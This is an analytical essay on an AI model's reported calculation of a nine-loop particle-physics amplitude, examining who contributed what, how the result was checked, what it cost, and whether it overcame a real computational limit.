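The following table divides up the work as far as the published accounts allow.

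| Part of the work | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| List of suitable problems | Von Hippel |
| Choice of the nine-loop problem | Anthropic's staff |
| Bootstrap, alphabets, rules for letters, antipodal duality | Published papers, mostly by Dixon and his co-authors |
| Known results at lower loops | The same papers and their data files |
| One-line prompt, reminders to continue and report | Anthropic's staff |
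| Plan of the calculation, programs, correction of errors | Claude |
| Reduction from 1.85 million unknowns to 76,000 | Claude, using known symmetries and the known duality |
| Format of the answer | Dixon's group designed it, and Claude chose to use it |
| Outside check of the result | Dixon |

Choosing the problem was probably the most important human contribution. Physicists already had a well-tested method for solving it and knew what a correct answer should look like in many limits. A problem without such a method would have required a different kind of work from Claude.

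Carrying out the method was still difficult. Dixon compared a calculation like this to a house of cards or a soufflé, because one wrong sign or programming error can ruin all of it. Physicists' papers also leave out many small steps, which Claude had to fill in to produce working programs. According to 新智元, Dixon thought Claude might understand his 2019 and 2023 papers better than anyone except him and his co-authors.

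Von Hippel wrote on 4gravitons that the good scientific AI systems can already carry out "this kind of recipe consistently" and that people who hadn't followed these systems closely would find the result more surprising than he did.

Using the duality to reduce the number of unknowns is the best candidate for an idea of Claude's own. It made the form factor calculation fit into memory, and the published eight-loop calculation hadn't used the duality in this way. But all the ingredients were in the literature, and using the duality in this direction is fairly natural to try once one knows about it, so it looks more like the resourcefulness of a good researcher than a new principle.

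Song He's group divided the work differently. The physicists designed the overall method themselves and used OpenAI's GPT-6 to calculate some of the constraints, according to Dixon's account in 新智元. They reached the nine-loop symbol at almost the same time, so it was also possible to get there without a model that ran with little supervision.

It is unclear from the press accounts whether Claude decided on its own to calculate the amplitude a second time or the two physicists asked it to. The only request in the opening prompt was for the amplitude. Claude planned a serious check of its own work if the second calculation was its idea, but if the physicists suggested it, they gave scientific direction as well as reminders to keep going.

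## How was the answer checked?

Von Hippel wrote on 4gravitons that Anthropic's staff had happened to pick a challenge that was "particularly easy to verify". The bootstrap is a bit like a sudoku, in that checking a completed grid is much quicker than filling it in. 新智元 also makes this comparison.

Claude's form factor calculation gives a sense of the gap. Solving 76,000 equations for 76,000 unknowns by ordinary Gaussian elimination takes about 150 trillion multiplications. Putting a finished solution back into the same equations takes about 6 billion, or 25,000 times fewer. (Both numbers are smaller in practice because most entries in the equations are zero.)

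A physicist can test the formula without knowing how Claude found it or whether Anthropic described the run accurately. The evidence for the formula is much stronger than the evidence for Anthropic's account of the run.

### More equations than unknowns

The one-loop case shows how a bootstrap tests itself. After symmetry and the final-entry condition, one unknown $\alpha$ is left, and in the collinear limit the ansatz becomes

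$$\alpha\left[-\tfrac12\ln^2 v - \tfrac12\ln^2\tfrac{u}{w} - \tfrac{\pi^2}{3}\right]$$

Physicists know the coefficients of all three terms from the five-particle amplitude, which gives three equations for one unknown. All three give $\alpha=1$. Any one of them would have been enough to determine $\alpha$, so the other two are checks. If the dilogarithm containing $v$ had the wrong sign, the first equation would give $\alpha=-1$ and the second $\alpha=1$, so no value of $\alpha$ would satisfy both.

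There are many more tests like this at nine loops. In the multi-Regge limit, for instance, the amplitude is a polynomial of degree eight in the large logarithm, so it has nine terms. Lower loop orders predict seven of them, and exact formulas predict the other two. Each term is a function of the remaining variables, with many coefficients to compare.

If a mistake scrambled the numbers at random, one surplus equation modulo a ten-digit prime would have only about a one in ten billion chance of still holding. But real mistakes aren't random. Most of the conditions require some combination of coefficients to be zero, so they would still hold if the right answer were multiplied by seven. Only a condition with a definite nonzero value, such as the collinear limit, can catch a wrong overall factor.

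Functions that vanish in the known limits, like the one Caron-Huot and colleagues found at six loops, are a bigger worry. Adding a multiple of such a function to the right answer gives a wrong answer that still passes the tests. Putting the answer back into the equations can't reveal this mistake, because the wrong answer solves them too. To rule it out, a physicist has to show that the equations have only one solution, which takes much of the work of solving them.

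### Claude's own checks

Claude repeated the form factor calculation with several large primes. This would catch a wrongly reconstructed coefficient or a computer fault, but not a wrong equation, since every repetition starts from the same ones.

The comparison between Claude's two calculations is a stronger check. All 107,053 nonzero coefficients agreed, and an error in one set of programs would be unlikely to produce the same wrong numbers in the other. The comparison also tests functions that vanish in the known limits. If the direct bootstrap had given one of them the wrong coefficient, comparison with the form factor would usually have exposed it. The exceptions are functions that are also zero everywhere on the surface where antipodal duality holds. For those, both calculations rely on the known limits and could share an error. Dixon and Liu had only three such coefficients left to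 find at eight loops, so this probably affects few coefficients at nine loops.

The comparison can't test the alphabet or the conjectured rules about neighbouring letters, because both calculations take them for granted.

### Dixon's two weeks

Anthropic's team gave Dixon the result on 1 September, and about two weeks later he confirmed that it was correct. Neither 新智元 nor 张 lists the limits and identities he tested.

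Dixon's earlier work suggests what the checks were. He and Liu had tested their eight-loop amplitude in several known limits, and his collaboration already had linear relations for checking any proposed nine-loop form factor, so he was unusually well prepared to check a machine-generated answer. Extending the predictions for the limits to nine loops presumably took some of the two weeks.

Dixon's check would catch a mistake that Claude had made in both calculations, such as misreading a definition in one of Dixon's papers. Dixon knows what the definitions mean, and his programs for the limits don't come from Claude. The check is less likely to catch a mistake in the shared theory, because he developed much of that theory. 张 calls the check independent but adds that other physicists still have to test and digest the details of the method.

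According to 新智元, Dixon also said that while he was verifying Claude's result, Claude was verifying all of his group's earlier work. There is some truth to this, because the predictions for the multi-Regge limit at nine loops depend on the amplitudes at lower loops, so an error in an old result could have left the new equations with no solution.

He also had no obvious reason to be lenient. His group had wanted to reach nine loops itself, and an error in Claude's files would have given it another chance to get there first. Kyle Cranmer, one of his collaborators, wrote on X that he had just learned that Anthropic had scooped them and that he was still taking it in.

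### The Chinese group's symbols

Song He's group did its calculation with different people directing the work and a different company's model helping. If its nine-loop symbol matched Claude's, it would be much less likely that a quirk of Claude's had affected both of Claude's own calculations. A match would not check the constants that a symbol drops, and the group also relied on the literature that Claude used.

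Neither 新智元 nor 张 reports a coefficient-by-coefficient comparison of the two sets of files. The nearest thing to one is in a technical paper from October, *Antipodal Self-Duality for Generalized Fishnets from Integrability*, where Dixon, Duhr and colleagues (2026) write that physicists have verified the duality through eight loops "and very recently at nine loops with the aid of AI". They cite Claude's results and the Chinese group's data side by side. Dixon knew about both results, and it would be odd to cite them together as support for the nine-loop check if they disagreed.

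The sentence also shows that specialists have started to use the nine-loop result as evidence for antipodal duality. Nobody has proved the duality, so evidence from a ninth loop order is useful. Dixon and colleagues explain the duality by a larger pattern, in which a form factor with four particles maps to itself when its words are reversed, but physicists have seen that pattern hold only through three loops and don't know where it comes from.

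Claude used the duality to guess part of the form factor, so the form factor calculation by itself is a partly circular test. The test is informative because the direct bootstrap, which didn't use the duality at all, agrees with the form factor.

Dixon co-wrote the October paper, so it isn't a second outside check. No paper devoted to the nine-loop calculation seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *The Disordered Universe 2025* (2026), a set of lectures from October, still gives eight loops as the record for these methods.

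### What a third party could rerun

The result files and a good deal of material for testing them are public. SLAC hosts the lower-loop amplitudes. *Symbol Representation of the Three Gluon Form Factor* (2024) is a data set with the form factor's symbol from one to five loops. *Another 8 loop form factor* (Dixon, 2025) links to SparseRREF, a program by Zhenjie Li for solving large systems of linear equations in which most coefficients are zero.

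| Material | Public? | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-loop result files and reference values | Yes | Testing the formula against symmetries and limits |
| Chinese group's symbols, two to nine loops | Yes | Comparing the two nine-loop symbols |
| Amplitudes and form factors at lower loops | Yes | Trying out new code on known answers |
| SparseRREF | Yes | Solving the equations again |
| Opening prompt and the model | Yes | Repeating the run |
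| Programs Claude wrote | Not with the results | Finding out exactly what Claude did |
| Logs of the run | Apparently not | Finding out what people contributed |
| Paper on the calculation | Apparently not | Following the method in detail |

Some tests are quick. Dixon's collaboration has a formula for the coefficient of the form factor word with one $a$ followed only by $f$s, and at nine loops it gives −265,686,220,800. The duality turns this into a prediction for the amplitude. Reversing the word and replacing the letters gives seventeen $\hat c$s followed by one $\hat d$. Each $f$ becomes a square root of $\hat c$, so the coefficient picks up seventeen factors of ½. Another factor of ½ comes from the formula's convention for $a$, which is the square root of the one in the duality. The result is

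$$-\frac{265{,}686{,}220{,}800}{2^{18}} = -\tfrac12\,(1\cdot3\cdot5\cdot7\cdot9\cdot11\cdot13\cdot15) = -1{,}013{,}512.5$$

The same steps give the correct value, −½, at one loop. This check covers only one word and relies on the duality, but an answer with the wrong overall factor would fail it.

Another quick test checks the constants, which the comparison between Claude's two calculations seems not to cover. The files give the amplitude's value at $u=v=w=1$. The eight-loop value is about −47.7 million, and the ratio between successive loop orders has been moving slowly from −13.9 towards −16. The nine-loop value should therefore be positive and around 670 million in the same normalisation. A value of 200 million would mean there was a serious error, but this test could easily miss a small error in one constant.

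Checking whether the coefficients are integers also helps. When Dixon and Li calculated the related eight-loop form factor, Dixon found that all 504,153 unknowns in its symbol were integers. The equations don't require integers, and a mistake in them would tend to produce fractions.

### The evidence for the account of the run

None of these tests shows how Claude got the answer. Claude could have reached a correct formula with one prompt and a few reminders, with weeks of expert coaching, or after ten unreported failed attempts.

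The dates show that Claude didn't copy the answer from a publication. Anthropic's team sent the result to Dixon more than two weeks before the Chinese group posted its symbols, and nobody had published a nine-loop answer before that. The short time between the challenge and the result also makes heavy human involvement less likely, but doesn't exclude it, since the Chinese group reached nine loops at about the same time with physicists in charge.

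Outsiders depend on Anthropic's two physicists for the rest. Dixon came in after the run ended, so he can vouch for the files but not for how Claude produced them. Von Hippel, who hadn't seen the logs, wrote on 4gravitons that he would look into them if he had a reason to be suspicious.

His reasons for believing the account vary in strength. The two could look up details while he was asking questions, which suggests that they had a real record in front of them, though he heard only the parts they read out. He also thought they had no polished message, but other people might have formed a different impression. His view that the run fits what Claude Science can do is a stronger reason because it rests on what other scientists have done with such systems, but it shows only that the account is plausible.

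The best argument for Anthropic's account is that anyone who can pay for the run can test it by giving the same public model the same prompt. A success would support the account. A single failure would be harder to interpret, because a language model doesn't do the same thing every time, but several failures in a row would suggest that Anthropic had been lucky or had left something out. The answer is now online, so the model would have to work without access to it in any repeat run.

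### Payments and credits

Anthropic paid von Hippel for the guest post, which discloses this at the end. He explained the arrangement on 4gravitons the same day. He had told the company that he would give his own opinion, not write an advertisement, and that it could propose only light edits. He signed nothing, not even a non-disclosure agreement, so that he could tell readers if Anthropic pushed him. By his account, Anthropic asked him to clarify a few things and add more detail on the science, and he didn't change his message.

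He had asked for the money because he is a freelancer and would otherwise have given up paid work. The rate was around the middle of what he earns from journalism, and he didn't expect a longer business relationship. Dixon reportedly received credits for using Claude.

Neither tie could make a wrong formula pass the tests in this section. The Chinese group's data is public, and any specialist who found a mistake in Claude's files would have good reason to announce it.

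The ties could affect judgements that no calculation can settle, such as how impressive the result is, how much credit Claude deserves, and which details to include. Von Hippel didn't oversell the result on his own blog, 4gravitons. He wrote that the problem was a lot easier than a Millennium problem, a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize, and that solving it was little evidence of whether AI can achieve field-defining breakthroughs. But the guest post appeared on Anthropic's website, and the company would have had little reason to commission a post about a failed attempt.

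His fee is less of a reason to doubt the account of the run than his sources are. An unpaid journalist would have had to rely on the same two employees, whose company benefits if readers believe that Claude worked almost alone. Publishing the logs would do more to settle how much Claude did alone than any payment arrangement would.

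## Did the computation fit an academic's budget?

Claude's nine-loop calculation would have cost a customer a few thousand dollars, mostly for running the language model. In August, von Hippel had asked on 4gravitons for a solution that uses "the kinds of computer resources an academic has access to". Many physics groups could afford that much, so the result meets his condition on the most natural reading. But he didn't say which costs count, and some don't appear on a customer's bill.

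### What each price covers

The published prices range from $100 to a few thousand dollars because they cover different amounts of work. 新智元 gives three:

- $100 for running the Python programs in the direct bootstrap
- $1,000 to $2,000 for each of the two routes (the direct bootstrap and the form factor), including the language model
- a few thousand dollars for both routes, which would be $2,000 to $4,000

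Von Hippel's figure of "$1,000 or so" matches the low end for one route. He also wrote on 4gravitons that the language model accounted for at least 90% of the computing cost, which fits the other numbers. If the direct bootstrap cost $1,000 in total, including $100 for its programs, the model cost $900, or 90%. If the total was $2,000, the model's share was 95%.

Nobody seems to have paid these prices. Anthropic's staff ran their own company's model, and SecurityLab says the $1,000 to $2,000 is the team's estimate of what an ordinary user would pay.

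### Is $100 plausible?

The $100 is for the equivalent of 96 processors running for a week:

$$96 \times 7 \times 24 = 16{,}128 \text{ processor-hours}$$

That makes about 0.6 cents per processor-hour, which is cheap. The table below uses rough prices from recent years.

| Where the programs run | Price per processor-hour | Cost of 16,128 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company, list price | 4–5 cents | $650–$810 |
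| Large cloud company, spare capacity | 0.5–2 cents | $80–$320 |
| University cluster, internal charge | 1–3 cents | $160–$480 |

Cloud companies sell spare capacity at a steep discount because they can take the machines back at short notice. A long calculation can run on these machines if it saves its progress. So $100 is possible, but only near the bottom of the range. At list prices, $100 would pay for about one day on 96 processors.

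The word "processor" is also ambiguous. Cloud companies often count each physical core as two processors, so 96 processors may mean 48 cores. Either way, the programs would fit on one large server.

Even if the programs had cost $800, the direct bootstrap would have cost between $1,700 and $2,700, and the language model would still have accounted for more than half of that.

Neither 新智元 nor SecurityLab gives a separate price for running the form factor programs, but it can be estimated from the size of the equations. A processor that does a billion multiplications per second would take about 40 hours to do the 150 trillion needed for 76,000 unknowns. Repeating this with several primes might take a few hundred hours, which would cost a few dollars. With the original 1.85 million unknowns, the same estimate gives about 590,000 hours for each prime, or more than $3,500 at the direct bootstrap's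 rate. Both estimates ignore the many zeros in the equations, and neither includes setting up the equations or translating 30 billion words into the amplitude.

### Why the model cost more than the calculation

Customers usually pay for a language model by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. At every step of a long task, the model has to use its earlier work, including the programs it has written and their error messages. The company providing the model can store this material in a partly processed form, called a cache, and charge less for reusing it. But a long run reuses it so often that the charges add up.

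An itemised bill for a different project, cybertronai's *Cost Rollup*, gives an idea of how the costs divide. One coordinating model and 58 workers used 1.13 billion tokens, which cost $3,879. Almost 95% of those tokens were read back from the cache, and reading them made up 41% of the bill. Storing tokens in the cache made up another 38%. The text the models wrote was less than 1% of the tokens but about 20% of the cost.

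That bill averaged about $3.40 per million tokens. At that rate, the $900 to $1,900 spent on the model in the direct bootstrap would buy roughly 260 to 550 million tokens. This is only a rough estimate, because Fable 5.1 may have had different prices and used the cache differently. For comparison, Schwartz used about 36 million tokens in his collider project with Claude Opus 4.5.

Von Hippel found it "crazy" that the model cost so much more than the calculation. He inferred that Claude used about ten times as much computing power as the job would have needed if a human had written the programs.

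That conversion from dollars to computing power is rough. The price of tokens may cover staff and profit as well as computing, so the model may have used less computing than its price suggests. A human programmer would also have needed trial runs. But an expert using specialised software instead of Python might have needed far fewer than 16,128 processor-hours.

A human would also have needed a salary. A postdoctoral researcher costs an American university very roughly $2,000 a week including benefits, so the model's work on the direct bootstrap cost no more than about a week of a postdoc's time. Dixon's group had been trying to reach nine loops since 2023, according to 新智元. Von Hippel's condition covers only computing, so salaries don't affect whether Claude met it, but a physicist deciding how to spend a grant would compare the cost of the model with the cost of a postdoc.

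### What academics can get

The direct bootstrap was a medium-sized job by academic standards, measured in processor-hours. The allocations in this table are approximate and change from year to year.

| Calculation or allocation | Processor-hours | Compared with the direct bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's collider project | about 40 | 1/400 |
| Claude's direct bootstrap | 16,128 | 1 |
| Free yearly allowance for a researcher at the University of Michigan | 80,000 | 5 times |
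| One calculation quoted at the Amplitudes 2026 conference | 100,000 | 6 times |
| Entry-level award from ACCESS, which shares out US supercomputer time | a few hundred thousand | over 10 times |
| Large award from INCITE, a US Department of Energy programme | tens of millions | over 1,000 times |

The cluster of twenty machines that von Hippel used as a student could have done the job too. With eight processors in each machine, it would have taken about four days, provided the machines had enough memory.

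The 100,000-hour figure comes from von Hippel's conference report on 4gravitons. Piotr Tourkine quoted it in a talk on the S-matrix bootstrap in higher dimensions, a method that uses general principles to find amplitudes. Academics can apply for time on the supercomputers that such calculations need, but they would often rather not depend on them. At the same conference, Zvi Bern said that physicists who calculate gravitational waves would ideally not need supercomputers at all, because they will have to go to still higher loops. Claude's direct bootstrap would fit an academic's budget even if supercomputers didn't count as an ordinary academic resource.

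An academic could also afford the cost. Von Hippel wrote that he had applied for grants with yearly travel budgets of more than $1,000, and he thought a result like this was a better use of the money than airfare. Even the full $4,000 for both routes is about what a physicist might spend on two overseas conferences. According to von Hippel, OpenAI spent $15 million on its solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is roughly 4,000 to 15,000 times what Claude's calculation would have cost.

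Kyle Cranmer, who works with Dixon, wrote on X that he wished their group had had the time and resources to put into the problem. He didn't say which resources he meant. The group could probably have found $4,000. It may have lacked people with time to spare, or a good reason to think a general-purpose language model could do the job. Before September, spending even $1,000 on this would have been a gamble.

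### Which costs should count?

Access to the model is the easiest cost to include. Von Hippel called Claude Science "reasonably affordable". Academics can only rent Claude, and Anthropic can raise the price or withdraw the model, but academics don't own national supercomputers either and have to apply for time on them. A stricter objection is that an outside academic may not have been able to buy the same run in August, before Fable 5.1 went on sale, but the model went on sale within days.

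The same work may also cost less through a subscription than at the token price. Herm-an's Workshop (2026), a personal blog, reports one user's calculation that tokens worth about $450 had cost him $180 through a subscription. At that ratio, one of Claude's routes would have cost $400 to $800. This is weak evidence because it comes from one person doing different work, and a run of several days could exceed a subscription's usage limits. The token price is the safer figure because a customer can pay it for as long as the run lasts. If Anthropic sells subscriptions below cost, its other customers or investors pay the difference, but universities and governments subsidise academic computing too.

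Failed attempts make a bigger difference, but nobody has published a success rate. If each attempt at a route costs $1,000 to $2,000 and half succeed, a physicist should expect to spend $2,000 to $4,000 to get one answer. If only one in ten succeeds, the expected cost is $10,000 to $20,000. A well-funded group could still pay that, but few theorists have that much to spare.

An academic who wanted the nine-loop amplitude would have to pay for every attempt at it, so the failed attempts belong in the budget, even though physicists rarely include their own abandoned runs when they say how long a calculation took. Anthropic's attempts at other problems, if there were any, don't belong in it, because a physicist interested only in nine loops wouldn't have to repeat them.

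The budget should also include testing. Claude's programs recalculated the known eight-loop answer, and SecurityLab reports that a thousand randomly chosen coefficients all matched the published ones. It is unclear whether the $100 includes this test or any of the trial runs Claude needed while correcting its programs.

The largest cost is training the model. AI companies spend far more on training a leading model than any physics department could afford, and customers don't pay for it separately. One argument for counting it is that Claude could not have done the calculation without it. Comparing two methods that give the same answer only by what they cost to run is misleading if one of them depends on an enormous earlier computation.

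Anthropic didn't train the model just for this problem. It sells the model for a huge number of other tasks, so one calculation's share of the training cost is tiny, and the token price probably covers some of it already. Physicists who use a cluster don't add the cost of designing its processors to their own calculation. If the full cost of training counted, no leading language model could meet the condition. Von Hippel addressed his challenge to the companies that build these models, so he can hardly have meant that.

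Leaving out training also fits his interest in tasks that seem to need more computers than anyone can build, because the computers that trained Claude already exist.

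## Did Claude overcome a computational limit?

Claude probably didn't overcome a computational limit. It calculated the nine-loop answer twice, and one of the calculations seems to have used the published bootstrap with no important shortcut. In August, von Hippel had asked on 4gravitons for proof that "a computational limit everyone expected to be a problem doesn't actually matter". Claude provided that, but mostly because physicists were wrong about where the limit was.

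### What each explanation predicts

One explanation is that the published method needed more computing power than an academic can get, and Claude found a way around this. The other is that the method was feasible all along, and physicists had overestimated how much computing power it needed.

If Claude got around a real limit, a well-written program using the published method should still need too much computing power today. Claude's programs should contain a step that isn't in the papers and that accounts for most of the reduction in computation. Physicists who don't know about that step should still be unable to get past eight loops. If physicists had overestimated the computation needed, the published method should reach nine loops without any such step, and other people should be able to get there in their own ways.

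How fast the work grows from one loop to the next also matters. If each loop multiplies the work by 16 or more, two further loops would cancel out the speedup from a program that runs a hundred times faster. Getting around the limit for good would mean slowing that growth. In the extreme case, a formula valid at every loop order would make ten loops hardly more difficult than nine.

Anthropic could test this with its records. Claude's programs also recalculated the known eight-loop answer, so Anthropic should be able to tell from the logs how much longer the nine-loop calculation took. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

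### A rough estimate of the work

The published counts of unknowns allow a crude estimate of the time and memory needed. Solving $N$ equations for $N$ unknowns by ordinary Gaussian elimination, modulo one prime, takes about $N^3/3$ multiplications, and storing all the coefficients takes $8N^2$ bytes. The table below assumes that each processor does a billion multiplications per second.

| System of equations | Unknowns | Processor-hours per prime | Memory for a full table |
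|---|---|---|---|
| Related eight-loop form factor, solved by Dixon and Li | 602,485 | 20,000 | 2.9 terabytes |
| Nine-loop form factor, as Pagès set it up | 1,012,059 | 96,000 | 8.2 terabytes |
| Nine-loop form factor, before Claude's reduction | 1.85 million | 590,000 | 27 terabytes |
| Nine-loop form factor, after Claude's reduction | 76,000 | 40 | 46 gigabytes |
| Last step of the direct nine-loop bootstrap, extrapolated | about 450,000 | 8,400 | 1.6 terabytes |

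Physicists had already solved the system in the first row by 2025. Solving these systems can take much less work than the figures show, because most entries in the equations are zero, but comparing the rows is still useful. By this measure, the nine-loop form factor needed between 5 and 29 times as much work as a calculation that two people had finished. That is a large increase, but it doesn't require more computers than anyone could build.

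The last row is more surprising, because building the final set of functions for the direct bootstrap looks like less work than the eight-loop calculation in the first row. The estimate of 8,400 hours is also within a factor of two of the 16,128 hours reported for Claude's programs. That is partly luck. Including the lower weights, the surplus equations and the comparison with known limits would raise the estimate, while accounting for the zeros in the equations would lower it. But it means Claude wouldn't have needed a secret shortcut to finish in the reported time.

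Nine loops looked hard partly because Dixon and his colleagues had published a growth factor, and "at least 16 times harder" sounds forbidding without a baseline. The estimate above also leaves out labour. Somebody had to write programs for seven more weights, work out the limits to nine loops and find every wrong sign. A physicist who calls a calculation too hard may well be thinking of the months of programming as much as the processor-hours.

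The history of the record also shows no sign of a computational limit at nine loops. Physicists took 12 years to get from three loops to eight, and the eight-loop record then stood for only three years, not 12 as the editors of 张's newspaper wrote in a comment on the result. Earlier records had lasted between two and four years, so the nine-loop result came roughly when the past pace would have led one to expect it.

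### The Chinese group reached ten loops

Physicists also got past eight loops without Claude's programs. On 17 September 2026, Song He and two of his students, Jirong Jing and Xiang Li, posted their nine-loop symbols on Zenodo. By 1 October, 韩 had reported that they had reached ten loops for both the MHV and the NMHV amplitude.

The nine-loop calculation took at most half a day for both amplitudes together. After the group improved its method, ten loops took less than a day. He stressed in the interview that these times exclude the group's work preparing the theory, algorithms, programs and input data.

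People did much of this preparation over several years. Zhenjie Li, who later worked with Dixon on the related eight-loop form factor, developed faster algorithms for the bootstrap as a doctoral student in He's group. Xiang Li and Xuhang Jiang then turned a series of calculation steps into programs the group could reuse. Xiang Li and Jing devised the newest part, a way to use symmetry at every step. Jing had just finished an undergraduate degree when he joined the project.

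AI had a narrower role, helping with the tedious calculations needed to impose the physical conditions and automating parts of the process. Dixon identified the model as OpenAI's GPT-6. On 4gravitons, von Hippel described the group's use of AI as "a much smaller amount of AI assistance" and credited the group with most of the nine-loop result. The group had the NMHV symbol, which Claude hadn't calculated, but not the complete MHV function.

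The new method could be evidence that physicists needed a new idea to reach nine loops. The six-particle MHV amplitude stays the same when $u$, $v$ and $w$ are swapped, and physicists had long used this to discard candidates at the end. They couldn't discard every asymmetric function at the start, because the computer needs asymmetric functions of lower weight to build a symmetric function of higher weight. At one loop, for example, the derivatives of the answer contain $\ln u$, $\ln v$ and $\ln w$ separately, and none of these is symmetric by itself.

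It can sort them, though. Under a swap of $u$ and $v$, any function splits into a part that stays the same and a part that changes sign:

$$\ln u = \tfrac12 \ln(uv) + \tfrac12 \ln\tfrac{u}{v}$$

The conditions for building functions treat $u$ and $v$ alike, so they never mix the two kinds. One system with $N$ unknowns becomes two systems with about $N/2$ each. Since the work grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, the total falls to

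$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^3 = \tfrac14$$

of what it was. All six orderings of $u$, $v$ and $w$ allow a finer sorting. In a large function space, the standard approach leaves two systems with a sixth of the unknowns each, and one with a third. The larger one occurs twice in identical form, so the computer only has to solve it once. The total work becomes

$$2\times\left(\tfrac16\right)^3+\left(\tfrac13\right)^3 \approx \tfrac1{22}$$

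He's group may differ in the details, but the estimate is consistent with what the group achieved. The largest system in the last step at nine loops would have about 150,000 unknowns, and a full table would need 180 gigabytes instead of 1.6 terabytes. That fits in the memory of a good workstation, and Han reports that the group can build its function spaces on one. With 64 processors, the elimination would take about six hours for each prime.

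A 22-fold saving is valuable, but each additional loop multiplies the elimination work by about 27, so the saving gains slightly less than one loop. The group's method therefore looks like a very good implementation of the bootstrap, and Claude's direct calculation apparently reached nine loops without it.

The ten-loop result pushed the limit back by a few loops, but it doesn't mean that the growth has stopped. If nine loops took the full half day, 27-fold growth would have made ten loops take about two weeks, so the group's improvements between the two calculations may have made the ten-loop calculation more than ten times faster. But if ten loops now takes one day and nobody improves the method again, eleven loops would take 27 days on the same machine, twelve would take two years and thirteen would take 54 years.

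After finding the MHV symbol, the group used antipodal duality to get the form factor from it. Dixon and Liu had worked in the opposite direction. No paper explaining the nine- or ten-loop calculation seems to have appeared yet.

### Did Claude invent anything?

The best case for a real breakthrough is Claude's form factor calculation, which used symmetry and antipodal duality to cut the number of unknowns about 24-fold. This reduces the work of ordinary elimination by a factor of about 14,000. If each loop multiplies the work by 16, that reduction more than offsets the work added by three loops.

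Symmetry may account for a factor of about 216 in that saving. The duality would then account for the remaining factor of about 64, which would still be equivalent to about one and a half loops.

But reaching nine loops didn't require this step, because the direct bootstrap got the same answer without the duality. By the crude estimate, solving the larger system would take 590,000 processor-hours per prime, which would need a supercomputer but is within the range of time that academics can apply for. Claude showed some ingenuity in getting around a shortage of memory on the computer it was using, but it didn't make an impossible calculation possible.

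There is less evidence about the direct bootstrap. Claude somehow had to cover the seven weights above the functions that SLAC provides, and it may have found a trick that nobody has noticed because the programs aren't public. If the programs contain such a trick, and the calculation was impractical without it, the case that Claude got around a real limit would be much stronger. The estimate of the work gives no particular reason to expect this.

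On the available evidence, Claude succeeded mainly by writing working software and sticking with the problem for several days. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a similar strength. After struggling to supervise Claude on a collider calculation, Schwartz let it look for problems that suited it. This led him to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for these calculations in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The connections it found were often correct but at first of little scientific interest, and Schwartz had to work with experts in those fields to find questions that mattered.

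The nine-loop problem suited Claude unusually well. The arithmetic is exact, the method is in the literature, and Claude could check its programs against the known answers at lower loops. Amplitudes researchers had already decided the answer was worth having, so Claude didn't need the kind of guidance Schwartz and his collaborators had to provide.

### Von Hippel's and Dixon's verdicts

Von Hippel had expected the problem to require a novel technique. "In the end, it didn't need that," he wrote on 4gravitons, citing the Chinese group's result as a reason for thinking so. He concluded that there were more easy problems left than he had thought, and that he had learned little about the larger risks that had motivated the challenge. 新智元 drew a similar lesson about easy problems in science as a whole, though one problem is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

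He did think the result was useful, calling it "a significant next step in an ongoing research program". He wrote that it shows a lot about what a theoretical physicist with $1,000 to spare can now do. He had already expected good scientific AI systems to be able to follow a recipe like this one, so he changed his mind more about how hard the problem was than about what AI can do.

Von Hippel also cautioned that the technology keeps improving, and that anyone who expects it to reach a limit has to argue for that limit. This is reasonable, because the nine-loop problem had looked like a safe example of a limit and wasn't. But there are good arguments for some limits. A computer that writes out a symbol word by word needs at least one step per word. The form factor has about 30 billion words at nine loops, and each further loop multiplies that by about 18. At fifteen loops there would be about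 $10^{18}$ words, and storing one eight-byte coefficient for each would take eight million one-terabyte drives. A better algorithm could avoid this only by not writing out the full list, for instance by finding a short formula that generates it.

Dixon was more impressed. He had thought a direct computation at nine loops would be too hard, and he regards carrying out the whole recipe as a considerable achievement. 新智元 quotes him as saying that most theoretical physicists he knows had long accepted that language models would eventually transform physics, but didn't know when the change would reach them. For him, it came on 1 September, when Anthropic's team sent him the answer.

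The two verdicts are compatible, because a calculation can need only a modest computer and still be too much trouble for nearly everyone who understands it. Von Hippel was looking for a way around a shortage of computing power, and there turned out not to be much of one. Dixon knows from years of getting the details right how many things can go wrong between the published method and a correct answer.

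The editors of 张's newspaper pointed out that Claude discovered no new physics and worked within a framework that people had already built. They concluded that AI is a powerful partner but not yet a source of new questions or models. That describes this result fairly, though von Hippel had deliberately chosen to test accomplishment rather than originality.

He, whose students had devised a new method, worried more about how students are trained. He told 韩 that the scarce things now are attention, scientific taste and judgement. He encourages his students to use AI, but they have to explain in their own words which conditions they used, why they calculated as they did and how they tested the result. He also sees high-loop calculations as a kind of theoretical experiment that tests whether a pattern from simple cases holds in harder ones. For that purpose, it matters little whether a person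 or an AI system wrote the programs.

### Does any of this bear on nanobots?

Claude probably didn't get around a real limit, so the result gives little support to von Hippel's original argument about nanobots and simulated minds. But the argument would have been weak even if Claude had.

One problem is that Claude's saving is far too small to make an exact simulation of a nanobot possible. Its reduction of the form factor equations saved a factor of about 14,000. In an exact simulation of the electrons in a molecule, each orbital, or place for electrons, can be empty, hold one electron with either of two spins, or hold two electrons. Every extra orbital therefore multiplies the number of arrangements by four. Seven extra orbitals multiply it by $4^7$, or 16,384, which would use up the whole saving. The simplest description of a single water molecule has seven orbitals, and a nanobot would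 have millions of atoms.

Shortcuts for amplitudes don't carry over easily even to neighbouring problems. The planar three-particle form factor has an alphabet of six letters. In *Bootstrapping the Full-Color Two-Loop Four-Point NMHV Form Factor*, Liu (2026) studied a form factor with four particles at only two loops and found 148 letters, compared with 78 in the planar limit. Going from six letters to 148 increases the number of possible four-letter words from 1,296 to about 480 million. The nine-loop calculation was feasible partly because physicists had spent decades choosing and studying an exceptionally simple case.

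Testing a nanobot designed on a computer would also be harder than checking an amplitude, because there would be few exact results to compare it with, and someone would eventually have to build it. For simulating a mind, the bigger obstacle may be a lack of measurements of the person's brain, which a faster algorithm can't provide.

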